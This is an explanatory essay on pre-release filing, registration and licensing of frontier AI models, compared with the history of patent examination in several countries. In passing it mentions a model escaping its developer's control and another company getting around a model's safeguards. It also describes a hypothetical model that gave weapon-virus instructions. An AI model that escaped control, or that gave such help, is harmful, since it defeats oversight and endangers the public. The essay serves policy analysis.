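# Whether pre-release filing or registration of frontier AI models can be a meaningful gate

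## What is a pre-release filing, and when does it count as a gate?

A pre-release filing is a set of documents that an AI developer submits to a public authority before people outside the company can use a model. It becomes a registration if the authority then adds the developer or the model to an official list. Several governments now require or request such filings, mostly for the largest general-purpose models. Officials can stop a release under some of these schemes, but under others they can do little more than keep the documents.

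*Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026), a section of state law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to companies that develop very large models and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Before offering such a model to customers in New York, a company must have a current statement on file with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and three contact people. The rule is a gate in the plain legal sense, because releasing the model without the statement is unlawful. But the statement contains nothing about the model, so a company with a dangerous model can file it as easily as a company with a harmless one and release the model the same day. A meaningful gate must also change which models come out, when they come out, or in what form.

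### Which models, and what counts as release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. That definition is too loose for a statute, because a company needs to know in advance whether the duty applies to it. Legislators have therefore mostly set a numerical threshold based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25, a tenth of that. A chip continuously performing 10^15 operations per second would take about 3,200 years to reach 10^26, while 50,000 such chips would take about 23 days.

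*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that the two thresholds also have different legal effects. In the EU, a model above 10^25 is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which brings it under the rules, but the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on its size, test results or number of users. By contrast, under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and which is no longer in force, the reporting duties covered a general-purpose model only if it exceeded 10^26, pending a fuller definition from the Commerce Department.

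Legislators like compute because developers can measure it and inspectors can verify it. Developers can also estimate it before training starts, so they know early whether they will have to file. Capability tends to rise with compute, but compute is only loosely connected to the danger the law is meant to address, because it is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for danger. Algorithms also improve, so a model of a given ability needs less compute over time, and a fixed threshold begins to miss models that its drafters would have wanted to catch.

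California's SB 1047, a safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, shows how much a law's coverage depends on its drafting. The May 2024 version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size. The final version dropped the performance test and required that the training run cost more than $100 million, by the developer's own reasonable assessment. This cost requirement made no difference at 2024 prices, but it would have exempted more and more large models as computing became cheaper.

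A government can instead define the category by testing what models can do. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2026) sets up a voluntary review for "covered frontier models". The government will set the threshold for that category through a classified benchmarking process, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. Capability tests measure danger more directly than a count of operations does, but a developer cannot tell from a public text whether its model qualifies and has to ask the government.

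Release means making a model available to people outside the company that built it. New York's definition excludes access that a developer gives outsiders mainly to help develop or evaluate the model, so sending a model to an independent testing firm does not count as release. Internal use is the developer's own use of the model, whether before release or without any release. A company can use a model for its own software and research for months without giving customers access, and a duty that begins at release does not cover that period. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, lists unauthorized deployment, for example inside the company, first among the five main difficulties its scheme would face.

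### From voluntary notice to approval

Filing rules range from a simple notice to a full licence. The most useful thing to know about any of them is its default rule, which sets the legal result if the authority does nothing by the deadline.

| Rule | What the official may do | If the official does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary notice | Look at what the developer offers, and comment | Release goes ahead, as it could have without any notice |
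| Mandatory filing | Send back an incomplete file; seek a penalty for a missing or false one | Release goes ahead once the file is in |
| Filing with a waiting period | Study the file before release, ask questions, use powers from other laws | Release goes ahead when the period ends |
| Filing with a power to object | Block the release, or ask a court to block it | Release goes ahead |
| Approval | Refuse permission after judging the product | Release stays unlawful |

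An official's failure to act holds up the developer only when release requires approval. Understaffing therefore delays products at a licensing office but lets them through at an office that can only object.

Executive Order 14409 sets up a voluntary notice with unusually generous access for the government. Developers may give the government a model for up to 30 days before they share it with "other trusted partners". Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* reports that, according to the order, nothing in the framework authorises mandatory licensing, permitting or preclearance. A company can skip the 30 days without breaking the law, even though they resemble a waiting period.

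A mandatory filing rule requires developers to submit information about a model but leaves the decision to release it with them. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) recommends this design. Developers would have to register a model before deployment and report details such as its size, its training compute and the results of their own safety tests, but the registry would impose no licensing requirement or mandatory standards.

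A waiting period gives the official only time. How useful that time is depends on what the official can do with it, which might include questioning the developer, warning another agency or going to court under a different statute. If the official can do none of these, the developer launches a few weeks later.

The strength of a power to object depends on who holds it and how quickly they must act. The American drug law of 1938 required firms to submit evidence of safety but gave the Food and Drug Administration only 60 days to deny an unsafe drug, so its nominal approval worked much like a right to object before a deadline. *Certified Safe* recounts that Congress lengthened the period to 180 days in 1962 and added clinical trials. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, recently circulated a draft federal bill under which the Commerce Department could not halt a model itself. According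 to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to do so, and no other agency could suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use.

Approval is at the strict end of the range. *Certified Safe* defines it as a scheme in which a firm cannot legally market a product, or in some cases develop it, until a regulator agrees that experiments on the product have demonstrated its safety. New aircraft designs go through this in the United States. The manufacturer and the Federal Aviation Administration work out tests together, the manufacturer builds prototypes, and production starts only once the agency is satisfied with the results. *Certified Safe* proposes a similar sequence for AI: permission before training, a list of requirements agreed during training, experiments against each requirement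 afterwards, and then a document stating the conditions of lawful release. Approval is the only scheme in the range that requires officials to know what a good experiment looks like.

### Completeness, novelty and safety

An office that receives a filing can check whether the required documents are present and complete (a formal check), whether the model is new compared with those already on record (a novelty check), or whether the model is safe enough to release (a substantive review). Outsiders can easily confuse these checks because all three can end with the same stamp.

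Suppose a company called Northfield files papers for a model called Heron. The law requires eight documents, including a report on whether the model helps people make biological weapons. A clerk checks that all eight are there and signed, then marks the file complete. A colleague compares Heron with the register and gives it its own number as a new model, because its size, training run and test scores match no earlier entry. In the biological weapons report, Northfield's testers record that Heron gave correct and usable instructions for growing a dangerous virus in 31 of 40 attempts, with its safeguards switched on. A biosecurity specialist would object at once, but the clerk is not a specialist and the law does not require him to assess what the documents say.

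Everything in Northfield's file is true. But if the company had falsely reported no successes in 40 attempts, the file would still have passed, because neither official reruns any tests. A harmless model could also fail where Heron passed if its developer forgot the fourth document.

### Four tests

Four questions help to place any real scheme, whatever its name.

1. **Can the authority refuse the filing?** Sending a file back for a missing page costs the developer a few days. Refusing it on the merits can end the launch. Many laws allow the first and say nothing of the second.
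2. **Must the developer wait?** If the developer may file and release on the same day, any official who reads the file is reading about a model that the public already has.
3. **Does anyone competent read it?** Reading here means more than opening the document. Someone has to understand the safety tests well enough to notice a weak one, and has to have the hours to do it.
4. **What does ignoring it cost?** New York's specific penalty for a missing statement, $1,000 a day, comes to $365,000 over a year, and it falls on companies with revenue above $500 million, though other penalties in the law may come on top. McKernon and colleagues propose fines set as a percentage of turnover. They also want a duty on businesses that use frontier models to check that a model is registered, which would threaten the developer's sales as well as its bank balance.

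A good answer to one question does not make up for a bad answer to another. If no competent person reads the filing, a long waiting period merely delays the release. If an expert reads it but has no power to refuse, she can write a memorandum, but the company can release the model before she finishes it.

### Legal form and practical effect

The four tests mostly concern what the law provides, but a scheme can be stronger or weaker in practice. Its name is also a poor guide to how it works. China calls its scheme for AI services a filing, which leaves open whether officials there now use it to approve products.

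Formal duties can have substantive effects in several ways. A developer that must publish its test results may run better tests, or fix a problem before it has to describe it. A false statement in a filing can expose the company to penalties later, even if no official read the filing when it came in. A filing can also alert an official who holds some other power. In June 2026 the US government used export controls, which are unrelated to model filings, against two Anthropic models already in use. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, access stopped on 12 June, the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July. An authority with a power like that may need a filing only to learn early that a model exists.

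A power to block a model can also be weaker than it looks. Anthropic's draft bill would let a court block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident disclosed by the leading laboratories has reached that scale. The power might still be used, since the test concerns future risk rather than past damage, but the record suggests that a judge would seldom see a case that clearly met it.

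The voluntary American review is the hardest of these to judge. Fenwick points out that declining is awkward for many of these developers because the federal government is a significant customer. Fenwick also notes that public release usually follows the trusted-partner stage, so a model can take more than 30 days to reach the open market. The review may therefore hold a model back for weeks even though it has no formal force. OpenAI submitted its Astra model in 2026, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "productive". But CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the framework is confidential and that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part, so outsiders cannot tell whether the review changed Astra or delayed its launch.

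## What do advocates and critics expect a registry of frontier models to do?

Advocates of a registry mostly want governments to learn things they now have to take on trust. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) complain that policymakers know only what AI companies choose to disclose. The companies can only guess what their rivals are building. Gillian Hadfield studies law and technology and had advised OpenAI since 2018, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had been a justice of the California Supreme Court, and Tim O'Reilly runs a technology publishing company.

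Their scheme would cover models near or slightly above the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. The developer would give the registry a confidential description of the model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would keep the model and the data files. A secure office in the Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security department could run the registry at first. Deploying or using an unregistered model would then be unlawful, so the rule would apply to customers as well as developers.

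*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), whose contributors included Hadfield and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, proposes a combination of safety standards, ways for regulators to see what developers are doing, and means of enforcing the standards. Registration would only help regulators see what developers are doing. Licensing would be a separate step, reserved for the most dangerous activities and used only if there were evidence of possible large-scale harm and weaker rules looked inadequate. Another reason to wait was that a licence would depend on compliance with safety standards, which barely existed for frontier models in 2023.

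### The fields, the readers and the date

The fullest design is the one by McKernon and colleagues, who wrote it with Hadfield as a co-author and with Cuéllar and O'Reilly as collaborators. Besides a model's size, training compute and test results, they would collect:

- the amount, type and origin of the training data;
- an outline of the model's architecture and of the hardware used to build it;
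- the security measures that protect the model from theft;
- whether the developer has published any of its components;
- a few plain sentences on what the model is for;
- the developer's arrangements for monitoring it after release.

Developers would confirm or correct each entry twice a year. A model would qualify if it passed any of several thresholds: 10^26 operations of training compute, 10^14 tokens of training data (a token is a word or part of one), or 10^12 active parameters, the numbers a model uses while running. The compute threshold would drop to 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on data from dangerous fields, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or shown to make work in those fields easier.

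Only approved officials would see the entries, but the public could check whether a particular model was registered, and developers could display a certificate or logo to prove it. McKernon and colleagues chose registration before public release over an earlier date, such as the start of training, because developers at that stage cannot yet report what a model can do or how much compute it will end up using. Developers would also have to file for many experiments that never reach the public. McKernon and colleagues accept that a model can do harm before release if someone steals it or the developer loses control of it.

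They would not require any particular safety test because they thought the available tests were too immature. They concede that reports of a developer's own tests may not stop the release of unsafe models. They also worry that passing a weak official test would make a model look safer to the public than it was.

### What needs a gate, and what needs only a list

A plain list would deliver most of what these proposals promise, and a gate would mainly help to make the list complete.

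| Expected benefit | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Officials know who is building which models | A complete list |
| Officials can forecast where the technology is heading | A list with compute, data and test results, kept up to date |
| Officials can find the models that an existing law covers, such as export controls | A list, with an early filing date if they are to act before release |
| Civil servants learn to judge safety tests | A list, and money for specialist staff |
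| Evasive developers stand out | A duty to register, and some way of finding those who do not |
| Unregistered models lose their customers | A gate |

The ban on unregistered models gives developers a strong reason to file, but once they have filed, it no longer restricts the model unless the model is removed from the register. Hadfield and colleagues would punish inadequate or deceptive disclosure with, at a minimum, removal, which would take the model off the market because nobody could lawfully use it. Since the penalty is for faulty disclosure, Northfield, which candidly reported what Heron could do, would keep its registration.

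Hadfield and colleagues also expect registration to separate scrupulous developers from the rest, so that law enforcement can concentrate on those who avoid a simple duty. This is plausible for a company that sells openly and refuses to file. It works less well for an unknown developer, because a missing entry doesn't show whether the developer is hiding a model or has never trained one.

### Can an agency run it?

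Cuéllar also co-wrote the most detailed critique of registration, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024). The group, based mainly at Stanford, doubts both that regulators can define which models to cover and that an agency could administer the resulting registry.

Researchers have no agreed way to measure catastrophic risk, so a trigger based on dangerous capabilities would leave much to the judgment of individual officials. A model below the threshold at release can also cross it later, after someone fine-tunes it, finds a better way to prompt it or connects it to other software. Compute is easier to measure, but smaller models keep catching up with larger ones. McKernon and colleagues accept this and expect governments to keep revising the thresholds until better tests can replace them. Missing a few models matters less for a register than for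 a gate, because officials can still learn a good deal about the models that are registered, while a gate gives no protection against a model it fails to cover.

Guha and colleagues' point about volume is weaker. They note that Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, held over 120,000 models, and that even a small fraction of these could overwhelm a registry. This would matter for a registry of all AI used in, say, hospitals and courts, but a frontier registry would be much smaller. McKernon and colleagues chose example thresholds that excluded every model released before January 2024.

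Objections about verification are harder to answer. Officials can check many of a developer's claims only by auditing the company in depth, and they may have neither the power nor the staff to do so. Guha and colleagues compare this to American food labels. Regulators had given up random sampling, and in 1994 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the accuracy of about 500,000 nutrition labels would depend largely on the food industry. Guha and colleagues also cite a sample of drug trials, almost 55% of which broke federal reporting rules despite the threat of daily fines.

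Even honest filers can produce a poor register. A 2020 executive order told US federal agencies to publish inventories of their own uses of AI. At most half of the agencies that demonstrably used AI did so, and Customs and Border Protection left out its facial recognition system until academics pointed out the omission. Frontier developers should find this easier because they know which large models they have trained, while a department may not know whether old software counts as AI. But developers have commercial secrets to protect and, for some models, a reason to stay off the register. Guha and colleagues recall that when the United States restricted exports of powerful chips, Nvidia designed slower ones that fell below the limit. An AI developer could similarly adjust a model to fail the test that would qualify it for registration, without making it less capable.

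A filing can also delay safety improvements. Developers often update a model to correct a fault, and Guha and colleagues warn that substantial paperwork for each release would slow these corrections. McKernon and colleagues would let minor versions share a registry entry, which leaves officials to decide what counts as minor.

### Registering companies instead

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, who later joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose basing the duty on the developer. The law would apply to a company once it spends more than a certain amount each year on AI research and development, or on computing power.

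Critics of training-compute thresholds mainly cite o1, a model that OpenAI released in September 2024, about two weeks before the veto of California's SB 1047. Many observers had expected the next advance to come from a much larger training run, but o1 had instead learned to reason at length before answering, and it did better on many tasks when it had more computing power to do so. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics although it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold, so training compute was already becoming a worse guide to ability.

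Training compute is also awkward to define. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the compute used to generate training data with one model should count towards the total for a second model trained on that data, and whether repeated work should count twice when a training run crashes and resumes from an earlier point. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that lawmakers could settle such questions, but states might settle them differently, and the same model could then qualify in one state and not in another. Companies would also have a reason to prefer whichever counting method kept them just below the threshold.

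A law aimed at companies could cover conduct that has little to do with any single model, such as how a developer protects its research secrets or watches for sabotage by its staff. It could also apply before release. Ball and Ramakrishnan nevertheless largely agree with advocates of registries about the purpose of regulation. They think improving public understanding of the risks is arguably the main task of a frontier AI law for now, and they would keep some rules about models within the wider regime.

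Their trigger is better than compute at finding the few firms that matter (they count five to ten in the United States), though it would miss a newcomer that built a powerful model cheaply. But it is an incomplete basis for a release gate, because a company can register in January and release an alarming model in June without changing its entry. New York's ownership statement has the same weakness. For officials to act on a release, the company has to tell them about that release, regardless of what brought the company under the law.

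### Licensing, incumbents and free speech

Opponents of licensing fear that a registry would be the first step towards it. McKernon and colleagues deny that their registry is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, and say that officials should add rules only when evidence shows a need. But they also say a registry could later make possible licences, compulsory outside testing, restricted access to the most powerful models, and mandatory off switches. Hadfield and colleagues likewise call registration a foundation for licensing where the public wants it. The opponents are therefore right that these proposals treat a registry as a possible step towards licensing. Whether that is a reason to reject a registry depends on one's view of licensing, which would normally require another law.

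An agency might gain some control over releases without a formal power to refuse them. Guha and colleagues point out that a disclosure duty can become so expensive that it works as a licence or even a ban. An official who is allowed to add questions to the form, or return it as inadequate, can also delay a release. A statute can guard against this by fixing the form's fields and giving the office a short deadline for objecting to an incomplete file.

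Critics complain that the cost of filing protects large companies from small ones. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a summary of the Guha article, warns that licensing could burden developers with fewer resources, hinder useful safety research and concentrate the market. It adds that many of these concerns apply to registration too. The federal AI inventory gives the complaint some support, since large agencies found it easier to comply than small ones did.

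Registration seems to place little burden on frontier developers at first. A company that can afford to train a frontier model can spare a few days for form-filling, and McKernon and colleagues mostly ask for information that it already has. The burden grows if the threshold stays fixed while computing becomes cheaper, because smaller firms and universities will eventually cross it. It grows much more if the filing must include expensive new tests. The drafters of a modest registry can avoid both problems, but a gate that depends on serious safety evidence cannot easily avoid requiring such tests.

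In the United States, requiring developers to file before release also raises a question under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that restrict speech before it occurs, and they can strike down a rule even if officials have no real discretion in applying it. In *Thomas v. Collins* (1945), the Supreme Court overturned the punishment of a union leader who had addressed workers in Texas without first registering as an organiser. In *Watchtower v. Stratton* (2002), it struck down a village's permit requirement for promoting a cause door to door, although the village issued the permits routinely and free of charge. If releasing a model is speech, a developer could object even to a purely clerical filing.

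It is uncertain whether courts would treat it that way. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. A developer that publishes its code for anyone to study probably has a better claim to free-speech protection than one that sells access to a service. Defenders of a registry can also point to existing duties. The Foreign Agents Registration Act, which Guha and colleagues describe, requires people who act for foreign principals to register with the Justice Department and file copies of the material they distribute. A requirement to file facts about a commercial product, with release allowed the same day, should be easier to defend than a power to refuse a model because of what it might output. The constitutional risk is therefore greatest for the schemes that would control releases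 most.

### Too weak, or a first step?

Supporters of approval think that registration wrongly leaves the decision to release a model with its developer. *Certified Safe* opens with the example of the S.E. Massengill company, which in 1937 made a liquid version of a common drug for strep throat, checked its flavour, appearance and fragrance, and shipped it around the United States. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died.

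A registry would have recorded the product, its maker and the three useless tests. If the form had asked for ingredients, a chemist who read the entry before the crates left might have noticed the poison, but someone with the power to hold the crates would still have had to act. The case for requiring approval is strongest for dangers like this one, which a competent outsider could have found before the sale. It is weaker when no one yet knows which test would reveal the danger. Anderljung and colleagues gave this reason for investing in standards before strict enforcement.

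Advocates of registration answer that governments must learn before they can judge. Hadfield and colleagues expect the office that runs the registry to become a "nucleus" of public expertise, and McKernon and colleagues would have the government do the work itself so that its own staff gain the skills. The history of drug regulation supports part of this argument. The Food and Drug Administration already had inspectors and chemists in 1937, sent nearly all of them out to retrieve the poison, and was in place when Congress granted it new powers the following year. But according to *Certified Safe*, Congress had favoured drug safety legislation for some time and acted only after the deaths. It strengthened the law again in 1962 after thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects, mostly abroad. On this evidence, an existing office makes a later gate easier to run, but legislators create the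 gate only after a disaster.

Receiving forms will not make staff experts, either. If developers choose their own tests and officials never run any, officials will learn how the industry tests its models but get little practice in telling a good test from a poor one. That practice costs money, and the federal body that evaluates AI models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has a budget of $15 million, according to Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, a 2026 argument for mandatory vetting. SB 1047 would have applied to a training run only if it cost more than six times that much.

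Some critics also fear that a registry would use up the political will for anything stronger. Guha and colleagues argue similarly that disclosure can let politicians adopt a palatable measure without acting directly, and can give the public false assurance. The June 2026 executive order on voluntary model sharing is a partial test of this fear. According to the Hoover Institution, the order was a reduced version of a more ambitious draft, which the president withdrew because he did not want to get in the way of American leadership in AI. The weaker measure therefore does not seem to have displaced the stronger one. Demands for more also continued after the order. Third Way argued for compulsory vetting, partly because a laboratory can leave a voluntary scheme whenever it likes. However, a few months in one country are thin evidence, and a compulsory registry might satisfy people whom a voluntary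 scheme did not.

When the government issued an export-control order against Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, the people who could stop a model worked separately from those who tested models. Third Way reports that another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. Those officials then acted without any systematic finding that Fable 5 was more dangerous than its rivals. A registry would help establish a competent gate only if its specialists could examine the models themselves and the officials with the power to intervene had to consult those specialists.

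## What happened when patent offices checked papers or novelty and nothing else?

A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to make, use and sell an invention for a fixed number of years in exchange for describing it publicly. Governments have granted patents after a full expert examination, after a search for earlier inventions, or after only a brief check of the paperwork. Officials in some patent offices received a technical document but could not act on what it described, and many proposed AI registries would have the same limits.

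### The United States, 1790 to 1836

Under the first American patent law, of 1790, the Secretary of State, the Secretary of War and the Attorney General decided on applications. Any two of them could grant a patent if they thought the invention "sufficiently useful and important", and they could refuse a patent if the invention was not new. According to IP Mall's *Legislative IP Acts (LIPA) / History Archive*, these officials, especially Thomas Jefferson, considered applications with great care, but their high offices left them little time for the work. In 1793 Congress made granting patents a clerical task, and anyone who filed the right papers and paid the fee received one.

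A Senate committee under John Ruggles of Maine reviewed the results in 1836. In *Senate Report Accompanying Senate Bill No. 239*, Ruggles explains that the 1793 Act did not plainly forbid officials to refuse a patent. The State Department had read it as forbidding refusal, probably because its officials did not want to use so important a power without a clear mandate. Ruggles had some sympathy for them, since the Act provided no appeal against a wrong refusal, a Secretary of State was unlikely to understand machinery, and examining every application would have left him little time for anything else.

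Officials issued an average of 26 patents a year in the 1790s and 535 a year in the decade before the report, with 776 in 1835 alone. By the end of March 1836 they had issued 9,731, more than double the number issued in England or France over the same period. Automatic granting was only part of the reason, because American manufacturing had also grown quickly since the War of 1812 and patents were cheap. Fees were $585 in England and $309 in France, while Ruggles's revenue estimate for 1836 implies about $30 in the United States.

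Ruggles thought a considerable portion of these patents were worthless and void, because they overlapped with each other or claimed what the public was already free to use. Some applicants copied a machine in the Patent Office's model room, altered it slightly, and applied for a patent. They sold the rights for individual states, counties and townships to buyers who could not detect the fraud. Other people patented things long in common use and toured the country threatening to prosecute anyone who used them. Most of their victims paid because the patent carried the government's seal. The committee heard estimates that Americans spent several hundred thousand dollars a year on void patents.

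Since no official could stop a bad patent, the courts had to deal with it afterwards. Ruggles described a large and growing number of lawsuits that burdened the judges and ruined the parties. An inventor with a sound patent could sue a copyist, but Ruggles thought a wise one would usually put up with the theft. The courts therefore corrected only the patents that somebody could afford to fight over. Buyers also came to distrust all patents, which hurt honest inventors.

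Ruggles was promoting a bill, and he gave no sample to show how many patents were void. The dollar figures he cited were other people's estimates. But the frauds he described are what one would expect from an office that had to grant a patent to every applicant whose papers were in order.

The 1836 reform gave the Patent Office professional examiners and the power to reject an invention that was not new. Applicants could appeal to a board chosen for its knowledge of the subject. At first, one "examining clerk" could manage the work, according to Scientific American's *The Patent Office*. According to a November 1837 piece in the journal of the Franklin Institute, reproduced in the *Patent History Materials Index*, the office could reject inventions that were old, trifling or contrary to the laws of nature, but it would exceed its powers if it refused a patent merely because an examiner thought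 the invention worthless.

Economic historians disagree about how much the design of a patent system contributed to growth. In *The Democratization of Invention* (2005), B. Zorina Khan credits American economic performance partly to a patent system that was open to ordinary inventors, and regards the British and French systems as products of oligarchic societies. In *The Patent System during the French Industrial Revolution* (2019), Galvez-Behar considers her judgment of France severe and blames the system's failure on weak supporting institutions. Neither historian isolates the effect of examiners. An English patent cost almost twenty times as much as an American one, so the two countries would probably have had different inventors and patents even if their officials had made the same checks.

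### Britain's search without a power to refuse

Before Britain introduced examination, it tried high fees and objections from rivals. Until 1852 an English patent cost about £100, roughly a skilled worker's annual wage, and an applicant might have to visit up to 35 offices. Competitors could also object in advance by filing a document called a caveat. Billington and Lane, in *Success and failure in England’s patent system*, studied applications from 1783 to 1834 and found no evidence that failed applications had less economic value than successful ones. They conclude that objectors used caveats to block threatening competitors, and that the system did not filter out poor patents.

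Parliament cut the fee to £25 in 1852 and to £4 in 1883. Applications rose from about 6,000 a year to more than 17,000 in 1884. The 1883 Act also introduced a formal check. Examiners compared the provisional description of an invention with the complete one that followed, and told the applicant to redraft if the two did not match. They did not look for earlier inventions.

High fees were a poor substitute for examination. *The impact of novelty examination on the regional distribution of patenting activity* (Tate, 2025) summarises the research. Christine MacLeod and colleagues studied steam engineering from 1852 to 1914 and judged 95% of applications to be of low social value. They concluded that high fees had not made up for the lack of an official novelty search and had kept out poorer inventors with good ideas. Tom Nicholas found no significant change in the quality of patents after the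 1883 fee cut. Both studies measure quality by whether the owner paid to renew the patent, which is imperfect because an inventor may let a good patent lapse for lack of money.

The case for searching earlier patents rested on a small sample. A Board of Trade committee chaired by Sir Edward Fry asked the Patent Office to check every complete specification (the full technical description of an invention) that it had accepted in the first week of June in each of three years. According to a 1902 newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's archive of old newspapers, earlier patents wholly covered about 6% of the inventions and partly covered another 35%. Together with a few obviously old inventions, these made up 41% of the sample, though historians usually quote 42%.

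Most of these patents contained something new, so the headline figure is easy to misread. *A Serious Evil*, a conference paper on British examination, also objects that the sample was extremely limited and subject to human error. It adds that the committee relied on the sample almost entirely, despite contrary evidence from patent agents and inventors. Later results give little reason to think the sample exaggerated the problem. When examiners began searching all applications in 1905, they found at least partial anticipation in 64% of them. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the examiners may have searched more thoroughly than the staff who checked the sample.

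Parliament passed the new law in 1902, and searches began in January 1905. *Financing Innovation* (Billington, Colvin and Coyle, 2025) describes the procedure. An examiner with scientific training searched the previous 50 years of British specifications and sent the applicant a list of any that anticipated the invention. The applicant could narrow the claims, withdraw, or do nothing. The examiner could not refuse the patent for lack of novelty. If the applicant did nothing, the office printed the list on the patent, where any competitor, investor or judge could read it.

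| | 1905 | 1909 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly anticipated | 1,308 | 1,048 | 1,002 |
| Partly anticipated | 8,238 | 10,552 | 10,401 |
| Not anticipated | 5,283 | 5,373 | 5,305 |
| Amended by the applicant after the search | 8,785 | 11,082 | 11,015 |
| Earlier patents listed on the new one by the office | 556 | 379 | 286 |

Applicants seldom let the office print its list, according to figures that Billington and colleagues took from the Patent Office's annual reports. In 1905, applicants amended 8,785 specifications, equal to 92% of the number that examiners had found anticipated. Anyone who saw an unanswered list would know that the patent might not survive a lawsuit, so applicants had a strong reason to give up doubtful claims.

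Investors seem to have noticed the difference. Billington and colleagues compared 132 patenting companies on the London Stock Exchange with 163 companies that did not patent. After examination began, average debt rose from 25% of assets to 28% at the patenting companies and stayed at 24% at the others. Allowing for differences in profits, reserves and size, the researchers estimated that examination raised debt by about 2.4 percentage points. The extra borrowing came from bonds, which companies sell to investors at large, rather than from banks. Before 1905, some companies had paid private experts to vouch for their patents. Nernst Electric Light, for example, quoted experts in its 1899 prospectus.

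The researchers think examination helped investors tell good patents from bad ones. They accept that examination may also have made patents more likely to survive in court, which would have made them better security for a loan even if investors had learned nothing about the inventions. The study cannot fully separate these effects.

An Act of 1907 allowed the Patent Office to refuse a patent for lack of novelty, but only if an earlier specification had wholly and specifically claimed the same invention. The Act's text contradicts Billington and colleagues' claim that it left examination unchanged, though they are right in the sense that applicants hardly changed their behaviour. The number of amendments equalled 94% of anticipated specifications in both 1907 and 1908, the first year of the new power. Publicity had already led most applicants to amend, at least when their inventions were only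 partly old.

### France's refusal to guarantee anything

French lawmakers rejected examination on principle. The revolutionary patent law of 1791 treated an invention as its inventor's natural property, so an official who examined it would be judging whether a citizen deserved a right he already had. Galvez-Behar reports that Stanislas de Boufflers, who presented the bill, also thought only public opinion, not officials, could judge whether new things were useful. A 15-year patent still cost 1,500 francs, or 1,000 days' pay for an ordinary worker.

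Under a new law in 1844, France still granted patents without prior examination and at the applicant's own risk. The government expressly declined to guarantee that the invention was real, new or of any merit, or that the description was accurate. French patents became known by the initials S.G.D.G., for *sans garantie du gouvernement*, "without government guarantee". The phrase addressed the problem that Ruggles had described in America, where swindlers used the government's seal to frighten people into paying. In Britain, witnesses raised the same worry in 1901, when they told the Fry Committee that the public might take an official search as a guarantee of novelty.

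The disclaimer accurately described what the government had checked, so it is a sensible label for any formal filing. It shows what lawmakers feared, but it isn't evidence that buyers read it. A manufacturer could still hope that they would notice the word "patented" and read no further.

Baudry (2019, *Examining inventions, shaping property*) found that French officials unofficially revived examination within a few years of 1791, despite the rule against it. They gave the work to an advisory committee of scientists, the Comité consultatif des arts et manufactures. By 1811 the committee was helping inventors improve their descriptions and telling them about earlier inventions. In the late 1830s it handled some 1,300 to 1,600 patents a year.

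The 1844 law reaffirmed the ban on examination but excluded medicines from patents, so somebody had to decide what counted as a medicine. Officials were supposed to decide from the title of the application alone. For *Les faux-semblants du droit de l'inventeur ou l'examen clandestin des brevets d'invention* (2009), a study of this "clandestine examination", Galvez-Behar read 87 of the committee's reports from 1903 to 1914 and found that about 72% concerned medicines. In a 1904 report on a hair-loss lotion, the committee's secretary declared that the committee did not judge the substance of patents and relied on what applicants said. But in the same report he went through the lotion's ingredients, could not identify a powder called "Fluoral", and mentioned that he had asked several experts about it.

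The secretary needed to know what was in the bottle because the legal outcome depended on it. An AI registry could drift into substantive review in the same way. If it must accept every complete file except those for, say, models designed to attack computer networks, its clerks will have to look beyond the developer's description to identify those models. They may do this well, as the French committee apparently did, taking about six weeks over each opinion and recommending acceptance in 57% of the cases. But they would do it without the powers, published standards or staff that a legislature would normally provide for a substantive review.

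### South Africa and Australia

South Africa still grants patents after checking only that the paperwork is in order. On 24 June 2021, its patent office accepted Stephen Thaler's application for a food container based on fractal geometry, according to IPWatchdog's *DABUS Gets Its First Patent in South Africa Under Formalities Examination* (2021). The form named DABUS, an AI system, as the inventor. The European and American patent offices had already rejected the same application. Adams & Adams' *South African Patent Office’s Recent Grant of a Patent for an Invention* (2021) reports that the entry for the inventor described the invention as "autonomously generated".

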